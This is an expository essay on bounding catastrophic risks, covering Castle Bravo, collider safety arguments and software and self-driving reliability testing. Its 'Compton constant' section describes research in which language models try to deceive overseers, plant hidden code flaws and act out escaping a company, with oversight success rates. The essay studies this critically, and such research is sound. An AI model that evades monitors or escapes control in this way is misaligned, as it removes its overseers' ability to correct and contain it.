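Eight years after the report, American bomb designers made a serious mistake in another calculation about fusion. The physicist Michael Nielsen compares the two cases in *Which Future?* (2026). In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. Its designers believed that only the lithium-6 would add to the explosion, and they expected a yield of about 6 megatons. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium much faster than they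 had expected. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and the bomb released 15 megatons. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed many, though the number of deaths is still disputed.

The designers' mistake was to leave out a reaction, and they could have repeated the calculation many times without noticing, because they would have left out the same reaction each time. Exaggerating doubtful quantities helps only if someone recognises that they are doubtful, and the designers evidently had no such doubt about lithium-7.

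The comparison favours the older calculation in one respect, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the danger, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo wanted to predict the yield. If the designers had wanted a limit, they might have assumed that every nucleus in the bomb would react, including the lithium-7. Still, the yield was 2.5 times what they expected, which gives some idea of how far wrong experts can be. An error of that size in the energy gained from nitrogen would have more than used up the margin of 1.6. It would have made little difference at the temperatures a bomb could produce in air, where the margin was far greater.

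Wiescher and Langanke point out that the nitrogen calculation by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller omitted the reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in it.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, raised the general objection in early 1946, when the United States was planning its first underwater nuclear test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak. More precise calculations cannot answer this objection. A second argument that does not rely on the same list of reactions would help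 more, as would a separate allowance for the chance that the argument is flawed, which later work on particle colliders proposed.

### The Compton constant

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to apply this kind of calculation to AI. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, escapes human control. (This is the paper that puts Compton's own figure at three in 100,000.) They studied scalable oversight, one way of keeping control, in which weaker AI systems that people trust supervise stronger ones.

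They set language models against each other in four games. One side tried to deceive or escape, and the other tried to stop it. One game involved finding a hidden traitor in a group, another debating in front of a judge, a third planting or detecting hidden flaws in computer code, and the last acting out an AI's escape from a company. The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

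P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_attacker − E_overseer)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines to show how skill in each game rose with general ability, and used them to calculate what would happen with stronger systems.

They also considered a chain in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Suppose that a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, that the AI it must control is 400 points more able, and that skill in the game rises point for point with ability. A direct contest is even, so oversight succeeds half the time. With one intermediate system, there are two contests, and the overseer in each has a 76 per cent chance of winning, so the chance of winning both is 58 per cent. With four contests, the chance of winning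 them all falls to 52 per cent, because oversight fails if any one is lost.

Engels and colleagues calculated that, for a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in finding the traitor, 10.0 per cent for the flawed code and 9.4 per cent for the escape. In debate, a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The main text of the research paper contains no such overall estimate. Its closest results are the failure rates of 90.0 per cent for the flawed code and 90.6 per cent for the escape.

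To turn those rates into a 90 per cent chance of losing control, one has to assume that:

- the gap is at least 400 points, and the fitted lines continue beyond the models that played
- one of the two hardest games represents real oversight better than debate does
- the AI tries to escape, as the researchers had instructed the models to do
- people rely on this kind of oversight alone, and a single failure means permanent loss of control.

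Anyone who accepts all this should take the figure seriously, but it is a conditional estimate and would not be a bound even if Tegmark had found 1 per cent instead of 90. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that all made ignition look more likely, so the real danger had to be smaller than their result indicated unless they had left something out. The assumptions about AI could make the estimate too high or too low. Other safeguards could make escape less likely than it was in the games, while a capable AI might use methods that none of the models tried. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their planted flaws are simpler than real attacks and that a game about escape differs from a real attempt.

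They also had no established law for extrapolating from the models they tested to much stronger ones. They had a straight line fitted to game results, and nobody knows why it should continue beyond those results. Their measure of general ability is also doubtful. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and called them imperfect. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, summarised an investigation which found that the site had let favoured companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. This can raise a model's rating without making the model more able. The investigators saw as many as 27 models from Meta in private testing in a single month.

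Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a hopeful conclusion from the same oversight paper. He thought people could supervise an AI more capable than its overseers if they limited how fast it could act and did not let the overseers fall too far behind. He suggested that a slow-witted guard might manage a genius if the guard could take a hundred actions for each one the genius took. If he is right, the Compton constant would vary with how people choose to run the systems.

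Engels and colleagues allow for some of this when they calculate how long control would last. If each attempt at oversight fails with probability *p* and there is one attempt every *τ* years, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With *p* at 10 per cent, that chance falls to a half after about six and a half years if there is one attempt a year, or about six and a half months if there is one a month. They suggest that wise policy could make such attempts less frequent, whereas no policy could have changed how readily nitrogen fuses.

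Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant themselves, and hopes that agreement among them would create the political will for global safety rules. Agreement would mean less than he hopes if every company used the same games and straight lines. Bethe's calculation was influential partly because it quickly convinced Teller, who had raised the alarm. A calculation about AI has to persuade people who disagree much more to begin with. Engels and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the risk of losing control negligible, and Geoffrey Hinton, who considers loss of control the default outcome. LeCun could reject the paper's assumptions even if he accepted all its arithmetic.

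Researchers could test the assumption about the lines by using those fitted in 2025 to predict how well newer models will play each side of the games, and then having the models play. Accurate predictions over several generations would make the lines more trustworthy, at least for models not far beyond those tested. But they would not show that an AI really trying to escape would behave like one playing a game.

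## Bounding a danger by what nature has already tried: particle colliders

A calculation covers only the reactions that someone thought to include, and the designers of Castle Bravo left one out. Evidence from nature can avoid this problem. If the feared process has already happened many times without harm, that record covers every reaction involved, even those unknown to physicists. For billions of years, cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have constantly struck planets, stars and one another in collisions similar to those in a collider.

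In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against the fear that a particle collision could trigger vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision could tip a tiny region into a more stable one. That change would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Hut and Rees counted the cosmic-ray collisions that happened near enough and long enough ago for any such change to have reached Earth by now.

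*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, updated the count to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at or above RHIC's energy. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

Suppose *N* natural collisions have done no harm, and each had the same chance *p* of causing harm. The chance of *N* harmless collisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−*Np*). If *p* were as high as 10/*N*, a harmless run that long would have a chance of only about 1 in 22,000, so *p* is unlikely to be much higher than 1/*N*. A collider that produces *n* collisions of the same kind then has a risk of roughly *n*/*N* at most. For RHIC, that limit is 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But RHIC collides gold nuclei, not iron, and nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Collisions between two such nuclei are therefore about 10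 billion times rarer, which raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

The argument requires natural collisions that match the collider's in every way that affects the risk, and observers who would know if one had done harm. Both requirements are harder to meet than they seem.

### Strangelets, the Moon and the stars

Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek wrote the RHIC review and set the limits that Kent criticised. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016), Wilczek had publicly called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments prompted a surge of questions from the media, and Brookhaven's director asked the four physicists to examine the possible disasters.

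RHIC was new because it would make hundreds of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, collide at high energy in one place. Other accelerators had already collided individual particles at higher energies, and even a batter hitting a fastball puts more energy into the collision than RHIC does, though over a vastly larger volume. A strangelet would contain many "strange" quarks as well as the "up" and "down" quarks found in ordinary nuclei.

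A strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump lasted long enough to come to rest and had a negative charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons around it and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to its growth.

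They considered all of these conditions unlikely, especially the production of a negative strangelet. Heavy-ion collisions are very hot and strangelets would be cold, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, fitted to data on ordinary nuclei, each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes it fifty times less likely to form, and each unit of strangeness makes it another five times less likely. The chance of producing a negative strangelet as heavy as twenty protons is then about one in 10⁴⁶ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime.

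Searches for strangelets at older accelerators had found none. Sandweiss led one of them, at Brookhaven's Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). The best searches showed that fewer than about one strangelet is produced per billion collisions. Even if that limit also applied at RHIC, its 200 billion collisions could produce up to 200 strangelets, so only collisions in nature had been numerous enough to give a useful limit.

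The Moon is a good place to look because it has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its soil. Iron nuclei from space with at least the energy of the AGS beam strike iron nuclei on its surface about 60 billion times a second. That makes about 10²⁸ collisions in five billion years, and none has turned the Moon into strange matter.

But when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, it strikes a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produces keeps moving and may break up against other nuclei in the soil before it stops. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this difference by assuming that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, which was slightly more cautious than the worst of the four cases they had calculated. They then counted the lunar collisions in four ways, using "gold" to mean all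 nuclei of roughly gold's weight or more.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Number after the allowance for break-up | Limit for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

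(The third limit is the one for which Kent gave two figures.)

The limit weakens as the natural collisions become more like RHIC's. In the last row, the Moon has had only as many effective trials as RHIC would have, so its survival is almost no evidence that RHIC is safe. Jaffe and colleagues relied most on the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies, and iron to be nearly as good a source as gold. The limit of 2 in 100 billion therefore depends on these theoretical judgements as well as on observation.

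Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rujula and Ulrich Heinz made harsher assumptions. They supposed that strangelets form only when nuclei as heavy as gold collide at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the colliding pair. The Moon then provides no limit, because every strangelet produced there would move too fast to survive. So they turned to interstellar space, where two cosmic rays sometimes meet almost head-on. A strangelet from such a collision could drift until a cloud of gas swept it up and collapsed into a star. It would then convert the star into strange matter, in an event resembling a supernova.

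They estimated that a typical star forms from the material in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of space. If each suitable collision has a probability *p* of producing a dangerous strangelet, that volume collects about 10¹⁶ × *p* dangerous strangelets over the galaxy's history. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, so *p* must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives the limit of 2 in 100 million that Kent discussed.

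This limit also has a loophole. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years that a star takes to form. One produced at RHIC would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing, while one produced in space would decay long before it reached a star. The lunar limit does not have this problem, because a strangelet on the Moon would meet nuclei as quickly as one at RHIC. To escape both limits, a dangerous strangelet would have to be short-lived and form only in the peculiar way that Dar and colleagues assumed.

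Jaffe and colleagues found this kind of reasoning exasperating. They wrote that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and added that an assumption which removes a limit does not make a disaster any more likely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that flaws in the astronomical limits left the theoretical case untouched. But he argued in his longer paper that a limit means little unless its users know how confident to be in its assumptions. He was right about the figures, because the Moon's survival cannot provide a reliable number without help from theory. Its survival still makes a disaster harder to imagine, since it rules out any strangelet that cosmic-ray iron can make and lunar soil can stop.

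### Black holes that might stay

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it could create microscopic black holes. Physicists designed it to collide protons at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). In some theories, space has small extra dimensions, and gravity becomes strong enough at short distances for such collisions to create black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off particles, a process called Hawking radiation.

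Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered the case for black hole evaporation very strong. Several derivations lead to the same result, and in quantum mechanics a heavy object generally decays unless a conservation law forbids it. They nevertheless examined what would happen if these black holes did not evaporate.

Some cosmic rays reach Earth with enough energy for collisions above 100 TeV. If the LHC can create black holes, cosmic rays have already been creating them in the atmosphere. But the natural ones would move much faster because they would keep the cosmic ray's momentum. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a few of its black holes might move slowly enough for Earth's gravity to hold them. If all the natural ones flew straight through Earth, its survival shows little about the danger from black holes that stay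 inside it.

This is not a serious difficulty for electrically charged black holes. Most new black holes would be charged because they would form from charged particles. Charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter, and Giddings and Mangano calculated that Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV, while the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. Since the Sun has lasted for billions of years, stable charged black holes cannot be a threat.

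A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. It might hit only one particle on its way through Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. A black hole could become neutral through a quantum process that rests on much the same principles as Hawking radiation, so it would be odd for black holes to lose their charge but not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly rule it out.

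Giddings and Mangano looked for something dense enough to stop a neutral black hole and found it in white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the Sun's mass in a ball roughly the size of Earth. If cosmic rays create stable black holes, some would lodge in white dwarfs and consume them. Giddings and Mangano deliberately assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars.

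The result depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger form to its ordinary one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do noticeable damage to Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs well before the stars reached the billion-year ages astronomers observe. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges, and those from 1.5 to 20 nanometres fall into both. With two extra dimensions, for example, a trapped black hole might consume Earth in tens of thousands of years, but then the old white dwarfs we observe should not exist.

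Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check. Their magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars that orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would create neutral black holes, and some of these would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. In a typical system a billion years old, about ten of the heaviest black holes the LHC could make would have reached the neutron star, even if only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons. Just one would consume the star within about ten million years. This check is less certain than the one from white dwarfs because it would weaken if the most energetic cosmic rays were nearly all heavy nuclei.

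### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Another weakness of Earth's survival as evidence is that nobody would be here if Earth had been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out this observer selection effect: people will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however few planets do. A typical region of space might suffer a catastrophe every 10,000 years, and Earth might have been extremely lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies similar reasoning to Earth's record of natural catastrophes, which observer selection can heavily skew.

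The simplest remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and that stars more than ten billion years old are common. White dwarfs are also suitable evidence, because astronomers would still be here if many of them had disappeared. This reasoning could fail if one object's collapse threw out particles that then destroyed Earth, but the survival of distant planets and stars makes that less plausible.

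The remedy does not work for vacuum decay. The destruction would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and anyone who can see other stars must be in a region it has not reached. Hut and Rees's enormous count of harmless collisions therefore has this bias.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to bound the risk of vacuum decay. If catastrophes strike at random and on average once every *τ* years, a region of space has a probability of e^(−*t*/*τ*) of surviving for *t* years. If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to survive to year 9.1 billion than to year 5.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and Earth's late formation would be surprising. After allowing for the rate at which habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9 per cent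 confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years.

They then used the RHIC review's statement that natural events would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. They divided one catastrophe per billion years by a thousand to get an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

Adrian Kent replied to a shorter version of the paper in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He argued that the date gives no information about dangers that begin only once a planet exists. Suppose strangelets destroy half of all planets before observers can evolve on them. This affects early and late planets equally, so the proportion of observers on late planets stays the same. The date matters only if the catastrophe can also ruin a region before its planets form. Vacuum decay would do that, but a passing black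 hole would probably be gone before a planet formed.

In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. With that restriction, the argument seems sound. Kent also criticized the figure of a thousandfold advantage of nature over accelerators. He wrote that the advantage is only tenfold on the most cautious assumptions about strangelets in the RHIC review, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. This matters less for vacuum decay, because Hut and Rees's count implies that natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by far more than a thousand to one.

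This reasoning does not help with dangers that have no natural counterpart. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as extinction through engineered microbes, because nothing comparable has been happening in nature.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published this correction for observer selection. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the delay as evidence that experts can miss a significant flaw in an important safety argument, and proposes a way to allow for flaws that nobody has found yet.

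When scientists report a probability of disaster, they are giving the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The possible flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the reported figure were one in a trillion, or even zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

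A second argument can reduce the total much more than a more precise version of the first. Suppose the second argument is just as reliable and its flaws are independent of the first's. The chance that both fail is then one in a million. If the risk would still be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the possibility of error contributes one in a billion, and the total is about two in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also invalidate the second, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the total is about 100 in a billion, or about 50 times higher.

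Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One study had found that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mainly from rounding and copying. When hospital staff gave a drug, they got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

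The figures are old, and error rates in biomedical papers and hospital wards are a poor guide to those in theoretical physics. Most rounding errors also leave the conclusion unchanged. Even so, physicists would have to be vastly more reliable than other careful people for the chance of a flaw in their argument to be below one in a billion. Dar and colleagues' argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

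Errors can enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin estimated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His error came from the theory rather than the arithmetic, because nobody at the time knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

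Johnson (2017) recalls in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that Mangano once put the probability of a disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson objected that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. A single argument therefore can't justify a number that small. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were only one in a trillion, the total probability would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times Mangano's figure.

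The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that only 1 in 10,000 such arguments has a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and said that the assessment of the LHC's safety should not end with CERN's report.

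Their caution seems excessive for strangelets. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and a mistake about lunar soil would not make strange matter stable or give it a negative charge. Even if the limit from the Moon failed completely, a disaster would still require the four unlikely conditions. If each had, for illustration, an independent 1 in 100 chance of holding, the risk given a flaw would be 1 in 100 million, far below 0.15 per cent. This argument is weaker if the flaw is in the theory of strange matter, because the same mistake could make several of the conditions more likely at once.

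Ord and colleagues preferred the way Giddings and Mangano had built their case, in which each argument applies if the one before it fails. If black holes do not evaporate, they probably cannot lose their charge, and the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. If they can lose their charge, white dwarfs provide the limit on the danger. Evaporation and loss of charge are not independent, because they depend on similar quantum principles, but this helps the case. If those principles failed, black holes would probably be both stable and charged, and the Sun's survival shows that such black holes are harmless. The evidence from white dwarfs depends on different things, mainly the ages of stars and how gravity behaves over distances much larger than the black hole. It shares one weakness with the argument from the Sun, because both rely on knowing how often cosmic rays would produce black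 holes.

Some people objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that a pencil has no plausible way to do this, so *not* dropping it seems equally likely to cause it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

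### Assessors with a stake in the result

Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, doubts that anyone can put a number on the chance that an assessment is flawed, and argues that judges should instead examine the people and institutions behind it. They could ask whether the assessors had conflicts of interest or were under pressure from their institution, and how far their case relied on untested assumptions. He considers the lack of disinterested experts a basic problem with collider safety, because the people who understand the physics generally belong to the field that wants the experiment.

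The collider reviews give him some support. Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel. Mangano, who worked at CERN, belonged to the LHC Safety Assessment Group, which reviewed the collider's safety for the laboratory in 2008. Kent found that in October 2002, after the RHIC panel had withdrawn its reassuring description of the limits, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

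On the other hand, the RHIC panel published the loopholes in its own limits, including the case in which the Moon provides no limit. Giddings and Mangano could have relied on Hawking radiation, as most of their colleagues did, but most of their long paper assumes that it does not occur. The assessors' interests do not seem to have corrupted the physics, though they may have affected how the results were presented and how readily people called them reassuring. Kent, who had no part in the experiments, caught those mistakes, but he is a theoretical physicist who could follow the calculations. A judge without that training might have noticed the conflict of interest but missed the error about 500 million years of safe running.

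The usual reply from within physics is that anyone can object to anything by citing unknown dangers. The philosopher Robert Crease gave this reply in *Unknown unknowns* (2016), written for the magazine *Physics World* in answer to a painter and poet who had warned that the LHC might destroy the world. Crease called the appeal to unknown unknowns a fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act. By the same reasoning, he wrote, someone could invent a theory that poetry drives people to mass murder and then demand a ban on poets. He would trust probabilities that come from sound principles and observed frequencies, as with coin tosses or human mortality, but not those based on assumptions people cannot check.

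Crease's reply works against someone who says only that something might go wrong. It works less well against Johnson, who asks about things a court can find out, such as who appointed the assessors and which assumptions they never tested. The reply applies equally to reassuring numbers, because a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC does not come from observed frequencies either. Crease would have to disregard that number along with the poet's fears.

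Ord and colleagues recommended a way to reduce bias while still relying on people who understand the physics. One team of experts would try to assess the risk objectively, a second would try to show that the danger was real, and the two would repeatedly criticise each other's work. The second team would need people who understood the experiment well enough to attack the assessment and had nothing to gain from the experiment going ahead, and a small field may have few such people.

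## Bounding a failure rate by testing

There is no natural record of how a new flight computer, self-driving car or AI model behaves, so developers have to run the trials themselves. They use the system many times, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in service. They can do this without a theory of why the system fails, which helps with software because there is often no such theory. But they need a great many tests to show that failures are rare.

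### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on each use, and *n* independent tests all go well. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, just as it was for harmless cosmic-ray collisions. To get an upper limit on *p*, statisticians look for the value that would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, they often take "very unlikely" to mean a 5 per cent chance:

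(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 100. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If one of the tests fails, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

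A system that passes ten thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To rule out more than one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the expected number of failures in *N* later uses can still be as high as 3*N*/*n*, so the ratio of tests to planned uses matters more than the number of tests. For colliders, natural cosmic-ray collisions served as tests and far outnumbered the planned collisions, but popular software is used more times than it is tested.

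### What a clean record is worth

The 95 per cent in the rule of three means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one series of tests in twenty would produce no failures. Most people want to know how likely the system is to keep working, which the 95 per cent does not measure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered that question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in.

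They first considered an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The same starting belief also gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, which is the rule of three.

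Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting belief is rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they asked how confident an observer would have to be before testing. In their example, the system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developer can test it for only a thousand hours. One starting belief that gives the required result already puts that chance at 46 per cent, so the test raises it by only four percentage points. Another puts it at 49.9 per cent. Nearly all the confidence comes from whatever justified the starting belief, which the developer has to defend separately.

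### Failures once in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini call requirements like these "ultra-high", and some industries have them. The airliner limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours is less extreme than it sounds. At that limit, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

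In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a requirement of this kind. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

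Developers normally repair the faults that testing uncovers. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before and the next fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures was about 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures and about 1/70 after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developer can't assume that the old version's record of running without failure applies to the new one.

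Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which researchers repaired six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent over six successive versions. If the chance kept falling at the same rate, the program would meet the airliner-style requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

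Just as engineers install spare parts to protect hardware from breakdowns, some software designers have separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, so an input that defeats one team is more likely to defeat another.

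Testing may not reveal that versions tend to fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10 billion hours. If the majority were actually wrong once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the majority's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

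Ultra-reliable software may still exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from many copies in use, after the company had committed to the design. The airliner rule avoided the difficulty by excluding software faults from its one-in-a-billion figure. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidelines that set no numerical target for software errors because the available methods could not show whether a program met one. The guidelines relied on good practice and documentation instead.

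### Test-driving a car for 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have a much less demanding standard to meet, which is the death rate with human drivers. In the United States in 2013, that rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, the minimum is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

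Even good cars will probably kill someone over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers.

| What the driving should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
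| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

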